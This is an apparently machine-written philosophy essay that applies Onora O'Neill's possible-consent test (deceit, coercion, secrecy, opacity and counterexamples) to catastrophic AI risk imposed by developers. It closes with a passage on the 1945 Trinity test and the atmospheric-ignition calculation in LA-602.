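# Secrecy, opacity and O'Neill's consent test applied to AI risk

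## O'Neill's test: could the people affected know and refuse?

Onora O'Neill's possible-consent test is a standard for judging whether a plan wrongs the people it affects. She developed it from Immanuel Kant's rule against using people "merely as a means". On her reading, a plan breaks this rule if the people it affects have no real opportunity to agree to it or refuse it, either because they cannot find out what the planner is really doing or because their refusal would change nothing. Her own examples are mostly small in scale, such as a borrower and a lender, an employer and a worker, or two lovers. The test also applies to dangers that a few people create for many others, including the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The people building an AI system may know things about its dangers that the public does not, and the public may have no way to stop them from building it.

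### Kant's false promise

Kant set out the rule in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as one version of the categorical imperative, which he held to be the supreme principle of morality. Philosophers call this version the formula of humanity. It requires every agent to treat humanity, in their own person and in anyone else's, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (the translation Samuel Kerstein uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*). Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, explains "humanity" here as the ability to act on rational principles and to set goals independently of inclination.

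Using people is wrong only when they are used "merely" as means. In Kant's own example, a client uses a mason to get a house, and the mason uses the client to get money. *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (O'Neill, 2004), a text that dates back to 1980, gives the example of a customer cashing a cheque. The customer needs the teller to get the cash, and the teller needs customers to earn a living. Both know what the transaction is and take part for their own reasons, so neither is merely using the other.

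Kant contrasts such dealings with a false promise. Someone short of money considers borrowing some and promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender, Kant writes, "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot share the borrower's purpose. Kant says very little more about what it is to use someone merely as a means, and his interpreters have argued over the passage ever since. The word "cannot" is difficult to interpret because the lender does agree to something when he hands over the money.

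On one reading, the lender cannot agree because no sensible person would want to make a loan that will never be repaid. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) uses a standard of this kind, and points out that people can rationally consent even to coercion. For example, most people would vote for a law that forces everyone, themselves included, to pay taxes. O'Neill instead takes "cannot" to mean a lack of opportunity. In a sentence Parfit quotes, she says that treating others as persons requires allowing them "the possibility either of consenting to or of dissenting from what is proposed". An act can meet either standard without meeting the other. A tax that every reasonable person would welcome might still come from a government that gave taxpayers no say, and a lender who knows all the facts might foolishly agree to a loan that will never be repaid.

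On O'Neill's account, the lender has no opportunity to agree to the borrower's maxim. A maxim, for Kant, is the principle on which a person acts, whether that is a settled policy or just the principle underlying a particular decision. For example, someone's maxim might be to give a tenth of this year's income to famine relief. O'Neill holds that anyone who acts intentionally has at least one maxim and can state it on reflection. Other scholars are less confident, and Kerstein warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* that specifying what Kant means by the term is notoriously difficult. A rough idea is enough for the false promise, where Kant formulates the borrower's maxim himself: when I believe I need money, I shall borrow it and promise to repay, though I know that this will never happen. A borrower who told the lender this could not get a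 loan on the strength of the promise.

### The kinds of consent that O'Neill rejects

O'Neill (1985), in *Between Consenting Adults*, reached her test by ruling out other accounts of what it takes to avoid using people and to treat them as persons, two ideals that almost everyone professes. She rejects the common view that it takes a warm, attentive manner, finding warmth neither necessary nor sufficient. A customer and a salesperson can deal with each other impersonally without either using the other, and charm makes a seducer more effective at using people.

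On another view, which relies on actual consent, an agent uses nobody so long as it does to people only what they have in fact agreed to. But people consent to an act under a particular description. A patient who agrees to give blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to the sale of the sample to a drug company, even though the blood is drawn in the same way. So a person can sincerely consent to a plan without consenting to the aspect of it that matters morally. Consent can also be spurious, the product of deception or manipulation. Kleingeld, who takes up this worry of O'Neill's, thinks a defender of actual consent can meet it by counting only genuine consent and spelling out what makes consent genuine. A defender who does this concedes a good deal to O'Neill, because they have to say what the person must have known and what choices were open to them, which are O'Neill's own two topics.

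One of Kleingeld's cases shows more clearly how little mere consent can justify. A dictator selects people from an ethnic group she is annihilating and subjects them to dangerous medical experiments. One victim is a radical utilitarian, someone who judges every act by the total good it does, and he sincerely consents in order to benefit humanity. The dictator laughs when she hears of it; she would have used him anyway. It would be odd to say that she uses all her victims merely as means except this one. Unlike O'Neill, Kleingeld concludes that an agent must, as a matter of principle, make the use of other people conditional on their actual consent. But both can agree that consent does not excuse a planner who would have ignored a refusal.

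The remaining candidate is hypothetical consent, meaning what a fully rational person would agree to. It avoids the problem of the misinformed or manipulated "yes" by not requiring the real person's answer at all, and O'Neill objects to it for that reason. It allows one person to coerce another in the name of the other's more rational self, a danger for which she refers to the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It also leaves open which aspects of an action the imagined person has to agree to. A more general objection underlies these: "If wants or rationalized preferences are morally fundamental, consent is of derivative concern." If all that matters is that people get what they would want on reflection, asking them is only a way of finding out what that is, and a good guess would do as well.

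Enoch (2017) identifies two standard objections to hypothetical consent, both similar to O'Neill's. One is that it can never substitute for actual consent. The other is that it adds nothing to the explanation, because the reasons a rational person would have for agreeing are already sufficient. If a government defends a new reservoir by insisting that any reasonable villager would accept it, it has given an argument for the reservoir, but it has not obtained anyone's agreement or given anyone a chance to refuse.

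O'Neill uses possible consent instead of actual consent or the consent people would give if they were perfectly rational. The people a plan affects must have had a real opportunity to agree or refuse. This standard is weaker than actual consent because the planner does not wrong someone who has that opportunity and lets the plan go ahead without agreeing to it. It is also stronger in one respect, because a signature doesn't count unless the signer could have learned what the form was for and could have declined to sign.

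### Deceit and coercion

Deception is one of the two standard ways O'Neill describes of taking away people's opportunity to consent or refuse. A deceiver has a surface intention and an underlying one. For example, a borrower offers to repay a loan on the first of the month but means to keep the money. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, quotes O'Neill's account of how the two fit together. The deceiver lets the victim see the surface intention, which misleadingly suggests some underlying maxim that the victim could accept. The lender infers an ordinary loan from the offer and agrees to that. The scheme works only while the borrower's real maxim stays hidden, so the lender can't agree to that maxim while the scheme is working.

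Suppose the lender discovers the deceit. He may still hand over the money, perhaps without revealing that he knows, but then he is making a gift and the promise no longer deceives him. O'Neill can therefore call consent to deceit impossible rather than just unlikely, because the knowledge required for consent would end the deceit. Christine Korsgaard, the other main defender of possible consent, argues in much the same way, but she tests the action itself, while O'Neill tests the maxim.

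Deceit also prevents people from refusing, though less obviously. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein describes an appliance repairer who tricks a customer into authorising an expensive repair. The customer can refuse the repair, but he cannot refuse to be lied to about his refrigerator, because he does not know it is happening. People who lack the relevant knowledge may be able to refuse other things, but they cannot refuse the plan as it really is.

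A person can be coerced while fully understanding what the coercer is doing. O'Neill (1986), in *A Simplified Account of Kant's Ethics*, describes a moneylender in an Indian village who threatens not to renew a vital loan unless the debtor gives him his land. The moneylender hides nothing, and the debtor understands the terms and could state the moneylender's maxim himself. But he cannot do without the loan, so he gives up the land. To a passer-by, this looks like an ordinary commercial deal. A maxim of coercion may be "brutally plain", as O'Neill puts it in a passage quoted by Kahn. The coercer does wrong by denying the victim the choice between consent and dissent.

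O'Neill admits that it is often unclear where hard bargaining becomes coercion. A threat of injury is easy to recognise. But in complicated institutions, where political and commercial negotiators routinely make threats of a sort, she calls the problem of identifying coercion and deception "immense". Her discussion of famine offers some guidance, since it shows that what looks like a sale can be coercive when one party is desperate.

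The background conditions of a transaction also help show whether people could refuse it. In a passage on prostitution that Kahn reproduces, O'Neill lists pimping, brothel-keeping and social ostracism as reasons to doubt that every deal between prostitute and client is free, and adds that the client may not be the one who coerces. Similarly, when dangers arise inside a market or a political system, it is often not any one firm that took away the public's power to refuse, since each firm can truthfully say that the public had no veto before the firm came along.

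### The knowledge condition and the refusal condition

The test has two conditions, which correspond to these two failures. The *knowledge condition* holds if those affected can find out what the planner is really proposing. The *refusal condition* holds if the planner changes or drops the plan when they refuse. The ideas are O'Neill's, though she does not use these labels. A plan must satisfy both conditions, because the false promise fails the knowledge condition and the moneylender's demand fails the refusal condition.

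Avoiding lies is not enough to satisfy the knowledge condition. O'Neill considers it unjust to "purchase" valuable land from people who do not understand commercial transactions, exclusive property or mineral rights, and who therefore do not see that accepting a few trinkets will destroy their way of life. Even if the buyer stated the terms accurately, the purchase would still be unjust, because the sellers would not understand them.

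The refusal condition requires more than a chance to say no. Kahn discusses a murderer who asks a victim for permission to shoot, is firmly refused, and shoots anyway. Japa Pallikkathayil, a critic of the test, takes possible consent to require only the asking, so the murderer would pass. Kahn answers that O'Neill never held so weak a view, and cites page 259 of her 1985 article. O'Neill writes there that if those "closely affected" have the possibility of dissent, they can force the initiator of the action to modify it, to desist, or to override them. An initiator who proceeds despite expressed dissent "undercuts any genuine possibility of refusing the proposal" and enforces it on others, and any consent that follows is spurious. Consulting people and then carrying on regardless of their dissent therefore fails the test.

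O'Neill says people can dissent only if they "can avert or modify the action by withholding consent and collaboration". This leaves open how much a refusal has to change, and Kerstein identifies a problem with it in his notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A mugger threatens to kill a victim who will not hand over all his money, the victim offers half without a struggle, and the mugger accepts. The victim has modified the action by withholding agreement, so he passes O'Neill's test for being able to dissent, yet he has plainly been coerced. Kerstein doubts that O'Neill would accept this implication, given what she says about coercion elsewhere. A sensible repair is to ask whether the change answers the refusal. People who object to a robbery or a danger need to be able to end it, and negotiating over its size is a poor substitute.

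The test needs some limit like "closely affected", since almost any plan affects somebody remotely and giving all of those people a veto would stop everything. But the phrase doesn't specify how to measure closeness. In O'Neill's main examples the parties deal with each other directly, so the question hardly arises. When a danger is spread over millions of people, it matters whether closeness depends on direct dealings or on how much a person stands to lose, because a stranger on another continent may have no dealings with the planner and still lose her life. If the stake is what counts, too many people are entitled to refuse for any planner to ask them one by one, a difficulty that O'Neill later took up for public policy.

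### Secrecy and opacity

People may be unaware of a danger because of secrecy or opacity. *Secrecy* means that someone knows the relevant fact and keeps it from those affected. *Opacity* means that even the technology's developer does not know the fact, or that the developer has published it in a form that those affected cannot use. For example, a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) may have estimated a new model's catastrophic risk, which is the chance that it leads to mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If the company withholds the estimate, that is secrecy. If nobody at the company can work out how the model will behave, or if the estimate appears only in a technical appendix that a few hundred people can follow, that is opacity.

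Secrecy is close to deceit, but a person can withhold a fact without creating a false belief, as shops do with their wholesale prices. Whether withholding a fact breaks the knowledge condition depends on how central the fact is to the plan. A customer who doesn't know a kettle's wholesale price still knows what he is buying, but he doesn't if the seller keeps quiet about the risk that it may explode, even if everything the seller says about it is true.

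Opacity is harder to judge by O'Neill's test, because there may be no hidden maxim and nobody withholding anything. A developer cannot disclose what it does not know, but it can disclose that it does not know. People sometimes agree to a risk they are told is unknown, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug. So the developer's ignorance need not make consent impossible, but it does when the developer also conceals that ignorance, because the opacity then involves secrecy too. The unusable document is closer to the trade of land for trinkets, because every sentence in it may be true and still leave its readers no better able to refuse.

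The remedies also differ. An organisation can end secrecy quickly by publishing what it has. Only research can remedy ignorance, and a report that the public cannot follow needs to be rewritten or explained by someone the public trusts. None of these remedies gives people the power to refuse, since villagers who have read everything about the dam upstream may still be unable to stop it.

### Fundamental maxims and real intentions

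O'Neill applies the test only to the fundamental maxim of an action, the principle that underlies it, and not to its incidental details. In a passage Kahn quotes from the 1985 article (p. 266), she says that people do not and cannot enable others to consent to every aspect of what they propose. A surgeon need not tell a patient the brand of thread, but should tell them if the operation is an experiment. Kahn notes that O'Neill deliberately changed her position from her first book, *Acting on Principle* (1975), by restricting the test in this way.

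The rule lets O'Neill excuse minor departures from openness within a decent plan. She writes that the jokes and surprises of friendship do not count as deceptions, though the same conduct on another maxim might be fraud or serious disrespect. Her critics have raised harder cases, including lying to a would-be murderer and rescuing someone unconscious, and they doubt that the rule can account for all of them.

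The test has another weakness, which matters more for large organisations. The same conduct can be described at many levels, and a planner can nearly always find a description that sounds acceptable. The moneylender, for example, can claim to be only enforcing prudent terms of credit. Kahn concedes that the appeal to fundamental maxims may strike some readers as sophistical, because it leaves them wondering when a deception really counts as a deception. O'Neill's safeguard is that the test applies to the intention on which a person really acts, "not to some prettified version that one may avow". If people's stated intentions ignore the normal and predictable results of their conduct, and they are not amazingly ignorant, she infers that they have not stated what they really intend. Her example is a couple who practise neither celibacy nor contraception and insist that they never meant to have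 more children.

The inference works well for likely results, such as conception in the couple's case, which they know is likely. A small chance of disaster is different, because someone who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing the neighbours can honestly say that he expects nobody to die. The risk can still be part of his maxim. If he has worked out the figure, weighed it and gone ahead, then running that risk is part of the policy he acts on, as it would not be for someone who never thought about it. Whether it is part of his *fundamental* maxim is less certain, and O'Neill's remarks do not settle it. A rough check is to ask whether an honest account of the plan could leave out the risk without misleading the neighbours, and at one in a thousand it hardly could.

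The test also applies only to agents that act on principles. O'Neill thinks Kantian ethics applies most readily to individuals but extends to agencies with decision-making procedures, such as corporations, governments and student unions. A company with a board and a written safety policy has something like a maxim, which outsiders can examine. A market or an arms race has no maxim, although each participant has one.

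Individuals cannot use the agency as an excuse, either. Holding a post adds to a person's responsibilities without removing any. An organisation's treasurer must keep records that a private person need not keep, and she still may not use others as mere means. O'Neill recalls that the judges at Nuremberg rejected the defence "I was only doing my job", at least for people whose command position left them some discretion.

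The test has these restrictions, but it requires comparatively little foresight. A utilitarian has to know how a plan will turn out to judge it. O'Neill's Kantian can often tell that a plan would be wrong without the "comprehensive causal knowledge that utilitarianism requires", because whether the people affected can know and refuse is already settled when someone acts on the plan. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay has still deceived the lender, even if an unexpected inheritance later allows them to repay the loan. Likewise, people who were exposed to a danger without a choice were still denied that choice, even if the danger never materialised.

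Kant's ban on treating people merely as means protects people whom somebody uses, and philosophers dispute whether that includes bystanders to a risk. Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a pilot who drops bombs solely to kill enemy combatants and foresees that innocent people nearby will be harmed. On one account the pilot does not use the bystanders, because he does nothing to them intentionally, though Kerstein adds that this does not make the bombing permissible. Kleingeld makes a similar objection to O'Neill, whose test covers anyone an action affects. If a man who never helps anyone lets a stranger drown, the stranger cannot agree to his maxim, yet Kant denied that such an egoist uses the person he leaves in need. Pallikkathayil, by contrast, counts violating someone's rights as treating her merely as a means, apparently even where nobody uses her. O'Neill's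 own wording allows a position between these. "Merely not to be used is not enough for being treated as a person," writes O'Neill (1990), in the reprint of *Between Consenting Adults*. People whom a plan exposes to danger without their knowledge, or without any say, may therefore have a complaint that they were not treated as persons, even if the planner never used them. "Unconsentable risk" is a convenient name for a danger imposed in this way, and it leaves open whether the people exposed to it count as used.

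## Emergencies, surprise parties and lies to murderers: cases against the test

Critics of O'Neill's test have mostly argued by counterexample, describing acts that leave someone unable to know or refuse but seem innocent or even admirable. If the critics are right, an act can fail the test without being wrong, and someone who secretly exposed other people to a danger might claim that their act was also an innocent exception. To assess that claim, we need to know why each exception seems innocent.

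### The unconscious jogger

A jogger collapses and a passer-by gives him CPR. He is unconscious, so he cannot know what she is doing or refuse it. If that were enough to make him a mere means, she would be acting wrongly, but almost nobody thinks she is.

The test could be revised to blame only people who have themselves made consent impossible. Under this version, the passer-by did nothing wrong, because she did not cause the collapse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample. One person knocks a man out with a drug, and someone uninvolved in the drugging sexually assaults him. The assailant did not make the man unable to consent, so the assault would not count as wrong under the revised test. People who find others already helpless cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that they did not cause the helplessness. The same goes for a company that builds something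 dangerous in a country where the public never had a say over such projects.

Korsgaard's version of the test better separates the rescuer from the assailant. *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2004) takes the words "could not possibly" literally, as O'Neill does, because force, coercion and deception by their nature give their victims no opportunity to consent. Whether the victim would have minded doesn't matter. *The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard 1986) describes a thief who steals something its owner meant to give him. She may not even be annoyed, but the thief has still used her as a mere means.

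Korsgaard shares O'Neill's two conditions, knowledge and some power over what happens, and derives a check from them: could you still really be doing what you are trying to do if the other person knew about it and had the power to stop you? If not, your action depends on her ignorance or powerlessness, and it fails. A thief, for example, cannot steal what the owner knowingly lets him take. CPR passes. If the jogger could somehow follow what the passer-by was doing, and could stop her but did not, she would still be resuscitating him. He needs CPR because he is helpless, but CPR does not work by exploiting his helplessness, as the assault does.

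Another reply to the jogger case depends on whether the test applies to the agent or the person affected. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, a later paper by Kahn, distinguishes agent-centred accounts of consent, which are based on the agent's maxim, from patient-centred ones, which are based on the condition of the person affected. Kerstein had described a taxi driver hypnotised into believing that he cannot turn down any request from a particular passenger. The passenger, unaware of this, asks for a ride to the airport. The driver cannot refuse, yet the passenger does not seem to wrong him. Kahn answers that O'Neill and Korsgaard both look at the maxim, and a passenger who would find another cab if the driver protested is acting on a maxim that leaves room for refusal. The same reasoning applies to a rescuer who would stop if the jogger came round and pushed her away. But this reading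 can also count against the agent. If people learn of a hidden danger through a leak, the planner's maxim was still to keep it from them.

### The surprise party and the witness

Suppose you are planning a surprise party for your wife. Your sister-in-law cannot keep a secret, so you lie to her about where you will be one afternoon, and she unwittingly helps quiet your wife's suspicions. You yourself have made it impossible for her to consent, so the lie is wrong even under the repaired test. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others find it hard to believe.

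O'Neill can reply that her test applies only to fundamental maxims. In a passage that Kahn quotes, she allows that when people act on morally acceptable fundamental principles, superficial departures from her standards may be "acceptable, or even required". On this view, your underlying principle is to please your wife, and the lie is a detail. But it is not obvious why the lie is superficial, since the party could not be a surprise without it. O'Neill cannot answer that your sister-in-law would have agreed if you had asked her, because she rejects appeals to hypothetical consent. A better explanation is that the lie deprives your sister-in-law of very little. It hides one afternoon's movements, and she will learn the truth at the party and can complain then. A lie that exposed her to serious injury would not be superficial, however much the party pleased your wife.

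Derek Parfit's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, has higher stakes. An innocent woman has witnessed a crime, and the criminal, Brown, will kill her unless he comes to believe something false. She could not lie to him convincingly, so you tell her the lie as if it were true. She believes it and repeats it to Brown in good faith, which saves her life.

The encyclopedia suggests that neither woman seems to be a mere means because each can share the deceiver's end. The sister-in-law has nothing against quieting your wife's suspicions, and the witness has strong reason to want Brown to believe the lie. The lender in Kant's example differs because he loses his money so that the borrower can keep it. The deception saves the witness's own life, so her case doesn't excuse someone who, to benefit somebody else, hides a danger from the people who will bear it.

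### Korsgaard on lying to a murderer

The most notorious case is Kant's own, from a 1797 essay, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Kant argues that one may not lie even then, and that a liar is responsible for whatever follows. If the victim has slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer leaves because of the lie and kills him in the street, others may justly accuse the liar of causing the death.

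Korsgaard argues that Kant's formula of universal law, another version of the categorical imperative, permits this lie. The formula forbids acting on a maxim that one could not also will as a universal law. On her reading, an action fails this test if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. A false promise fails because nobody would believe such promises any more. But a lie to the murderer would still work, because he assumes that the householder does not know who he is and would expect an honest answer even if everyone lied to murderers. The householder could even announce in advance that she would lie to murderers. The murderer, she says, has put himself in a "morally unprotected position" by concealing his purpose.

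The formula of humanity still condemns the lie, because the lie works only if the murderer does not know it is one. Korsgaard concludes that the two formulas serve different purposes. She draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society, and non-ideal theory, which deals with injustice and other bad conditions. The formula of humanity is the standard for everyday life. When following it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the formula of universal law sets a limit that nobody may cross. She compares this to Kant's laws of war, which allow a nation to defend itself but require it to fight with eventual peace in view.

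Her permission to lie is narrow because it depends on the murderer's methods. She points out that it does not allow us to lie to people, or use violence against them, just because we think their purposes are bad. If the murderer openly said why he had come, he would not be deceiving anyone, so her argument would no longer apply. The householder would have to refuse to answer, and could lie only if he tried to force her to answer, which many people will find too strict.

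In another respect the argument seems too lenient. Suppose a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find suitable people to give money to. Someone who sees through the pretence could lie about her circumstances and collect the money. Korsgaard admits that her argument cannot show that this lie is impermissible, because the philanthropist is a deceiver too. She can say only that it has nothing in its favour, since the person answering the survey lacks the householder's reasons for lying, which are a duty to help her friend and a duty to herself not to let a murderer exploit her honesty. The best response to the philanthropist is to tell him that you know what he is doing.

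The permission covers lies to wrongdoers, so it does not obviously cover the lie to Parfit's witness, who has deceived nobody. Even if you are entitled to deceive Brown, you still have to justify deceiving the witness. Likewise, a government that misleads its own citizens to mislead an enemy still has to justify deceiving its citizens.

Korsgaard also keeps a version of Kant's harsh remark about consequences. Someone who gives other people the facts and lets them decide is responsible only for her own part in what happens, while a liar "takes the world into his own hands" and is responsible for the results, good or bad, at least in his own conscience.

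### Muggers, police and people without coats

The test has a similar problem with force. Suppose two muggers attack you, and you shove one into the other to escape. You use the mugger you push, and he cannot prevent this by refusing. Police officers also don't need a burglar's permission to arrest him. Pallikkathayil, whose argument Kahn sets out, objects that the possible-consent test rules out every action that depends on force, coercion or deception. She thinks this is wrong in itself and a misreading of Kant, who permitted force in at least four situations: defending oneself, compelling others to leave the lawless "state of nature" and live under common laws, enforcing those laws, and punishing criminals.

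Kahn offers two answers on O'Neill's behalf. The first is that force is not part of the fundamental maxim in these cases. A woman who fights off an attacker is acting on a principle of self-protection, and the force is incidental. The second is that some uses of force may be necessary for consent to be possible at all. People can agree or refuse only if others are not free to rob or coerce them, and self-defence, laws and courts help to secure that condition.

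The appeal to fundamental maxims is weak on its own, because a mugger, like the moneylender, can find an acceptable description of what he is doing. The appeal to background conditions is more convincing because it excuses only force that protects people's power to refuse. It excuses a police officer who stops a robbery, but not a government that clears a village to build a profitable reservoir. It also resolves the case of the two muggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers exempting anyone who uses a person to prevent himself or someone else from becoming a mere means, but warns that such clauses would make the test unwieldy. Kahn's approach has less need for this exemption because it already counts self-defence among the conditions that make consent possible.

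Another of Pallikkathayil's cases involves no force. Before going out, you look through the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, and one man signals you to stop. You are using the passers-by to decide how to dress, but Pallikkathayil thinks you may keep looking, even in a world where everyone behaves well. Kahn replies that the man could at most require you not to look at him, and that having a right to look does not always make it decent to do so. It would be disrespectful to stare at someone with a severe disfigurement. His reply is reasonable, but the case still shows that some refusals matter more than others. A man in a public street has little claim to control who sees his coat, much less than he has to control what goes into his lungs.

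Pallikkathayil builds her account on claims of this kind. She holds that we treat someone merely as a means when we violate his rights or express a denial of his equal standing, and that rights become definite and enforceable only under a state. Her account therefore works best where the law is settled. If a danger is so new that no legislature has dealt with it, the relevant rights may be indefinite, but we can still ask whether the people exposed to it could know about it and refuse.

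### One person and a million

In the most extreme counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we use one person to save a million others from a nuclear conflagration, without giving him any chance to prevent this use. He has attacked nobody, unlike the mugger, and he may gain nothing, unlike the witness, so the replies to those cases do not help. Kant held that the ban on using people merely as means is absolute. Some philosophers think that using the one person would be permissible, and they treat the ban as *pro tanto*, meaning that it always gives us a strong reason against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

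Philosophers who take this view have to say when the ban may be broken. A common answer is that we may depart from ordinary standards when keeping to them would have very bad consequences. Korsgaard objects that this leaves us to decide how bad is bad enough, and doesn't explain why slightly bad consequences wouldn't also justify a departure. She prefers a threshold that comes from the ideal itself. Rawls, for example, permits a temporary inequality where poverty or ignorance has made equal liberty an empty formality, if the inequality helps to make that liberty real. By the same reasoning, a planner might be justified in denying people a say if that were the only way to preserve their ability to have one, but not merely to make them richer.

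In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn keeps the absolute ban on using people merely as means but drops the consent condition. Deciding whether an act violates the ban then requires judging the act's meaning, which depends on understanding the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture. This makes an absolute ban easier to accept, because one can judge that a hard case falls outside it. But Kahn's approach gives much less guidance than O'Neill's test.

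The *pro tanto* view seems more candid because it lets someone who uses one person to save a million admit that the person had a serious complaint, and still believe that using him was right. Korsgaard likewise thinks it appropriate to regret departing from an ideal standard, even for good reasons. The example is also unusually simple, because it assumes that the million are in danger, that using the one person will save them and that nothing else would. A real planner would have to establish all of this first.

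### Rival accounts

Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by abandoning possible consent. Kleingeld requires actual consent instead, and defends this view against later criticism in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024). She can say that the passer-by in the park is only helping the jogger and so does not use him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physician who enrols an unconscious patient in a study because the experimental treatment is the only way to save him. The physician uses the patient without his consent, yet hardly seems to wrong him. G. A. Cohen gives a more trivial example, in which someone positions herself so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes.

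*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* raises a different objection to Kleingeld, who stresses that the ban protects only people we use. If so, the other half of Kant's formula, which tells us to treat people as ends, should have the same limit. We would then have no positive duties under it to anyone we are not using, including bystanders to a risk.

Melissa Fahmy's account of the ban rests on duties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, one person uses another merely as a means exactly when she uses him and thereby violates a duty she owes him. This gives sensible answers about the rescuer, who violates no duty to the jogger, and about the assailant, who plainly violates one. But to apply it, we have to know what people owe each other. In the case of a hidden danger, we would have to decide whether the planner owed people the information or a say in the decision, which is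 usually what the dispute is about.

Kerstein describes ordinary cases that count against several accounts of treating people merely as means. In *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), he notes that on one interpretation a tennis player treats her opponent merely as a means just by trying to win the tournament, because the opponent wants to win too and so cannot share her end. He also challenges Korsgaard's claim that we wrong people when we prevent them from choosing whether to contribute to our ends. In his example, some young men lost on a mountain secretly follow a hiker who knows the way down, because they are too embarrassed to ask him for help. They prevent him from choosing whether to guide them, yet they seem to do him no wrong.

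Lina Papadaki replies that preventing a choice is wrong only if the person has a right to make it, and the hiker may have no right to decide who walks behind him. This is plausible, but we then need an account of rights before we can judge the case. Papadaki also proposes a test of rational consent. On her view, an agent does not treat someone merely as a means if that person could withhold consent only by giving up the end of respecting humanity, which every rational being must have. In a later paper, Kahn criticises this as circular, because we cannot tell what respecting humanity requires without knowing what it is to use someone merely as a means.

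A more troubling case for Parfit's version of rational consent is a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save five other people with his organs. Saving five lives may give the patient sufficient reason to agree, even though he also has sufficient reason to refuse. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Parfit's account may imply that the surgeon does not treat him merely as a means, even if he is begging for his life. O'Neill's test avoids this result because it depends on whether he can actually stop the surgeon.

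Kahn's later paper rejects every consent reading of Kant, including O'Neill's. Translators usually render the German verb in the false-promise passage, *einstimmen*, as "agree", but Kahn thinks "align" or "attune" would be closer. He lists twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and argues that in most of them "consent" would be strained or make no sense. It does fit in a passage on public law, where Kant says that a law is not rightful if an entire people could not possibly agree to it. O'Neill's test may be a good moral standard even if Kahn is right about the German and Kant did not hold it.

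His other objection is stronger. A servile person, who thinks too little of himself, may consent to being a mere means for somebody else. Something is wrong here even though he has the knowledge and the opportunity to refuse. O'Neill's test doesn't detect this, so a plan that passes it may still be objectionable on other grounds.

### Excuses for a secretive developer

Suppose a company develops a dangerous technology in secret and, when people find out, defends itself by appealing to one of these cases.

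A company might claim that there was an emergency. A passer-by who helps an unconscious jogger in the park has a good excuse for not asking him first, because he cannot answer, she acts for his sake, and her help does not depend on keeping him unconscious. The public can be asked, and a project that lasts for years leaves plenty of time to do so. An emergency could excuse a company that took a risky step overnight to contain a failing system, if waiting would have led to deaths and the company explained itself the next morning. It could not excuse continued silence after that. The excuse would also be weaker if the company's own haste had caused the emergency, just as the passer-by would deserve less credit for helping if she had knocked the jogger down.

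A company that claims to be protecting someone has to say whom. If it is protecting the people it deceives or keeps uninformed, it can compare itself to the man who deceives Parfit's witness, but it must show that telling them would defeat the purpose, as telling the witness would have done. If other people benefit, it is relying on the case of the million, and must show that the benefit was enormous and close to certain and that there was no open way to achieve it. Even then, the comparison may not hold, because only one person bears the burden in that example, while a project with a catastrophic risk also endangers the many people who are meant to benefit.

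The company might instead say that it was stopping a wrongdoer, such as an unscrupulous rival that would otherwise have built the technology first. Korsgaard's argument gives this defence some support if the rival is using deceit or force. Predicting that somebody else would do worse is not enough, since she thinks we should not act on the assumption that other people will behave badly. Her argument also does not permit deceiving the public, which has done nothing to lose its protection.

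A company may be unable to keep something from a rival without keeping it from everyone, but it does not have to lie about doing so. Korsgaard points out that agreeing to remain uninformed is different from agreeing to be deceived. A patient, for example, can ask her doctor not to tell her if she is fatally ill. A developer could likewise announce what kinds of facts it withholds and why, and people could then object to the policy. They would have a real chance to refuse only if the developer changed course when they objected.

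## The 1945 Trinity test: a secret estimate of a small risk

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Some of the project's physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, though their calculations had convinced most of them that it would not. Radioactive fallout was a far more likely danger but threatened fewer people, and it drifted over nearby homes. The public did not know about either danger and could not refuse either, but the two differ in ways that matter for O'Neill's test.

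### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Edward Teller, one of about eight physicists meeting at Berkeley in 1942, asked whether an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more reactions. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the worry. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the head of the laboratory's theoretical division, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains the 1991 interview in which Bethe told this story.

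CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), an opinion piece, quotes Compton's resolve that the bombs must never be made without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled thinking it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Like an ordinary fire, a nuclear reaction in air spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei produce energy, while fast-moving electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the two rates over a range of temperatures and found that the losses were always greater. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst. For example, nobody had measured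 how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a reaction every time two nuclei came close enough to touch.

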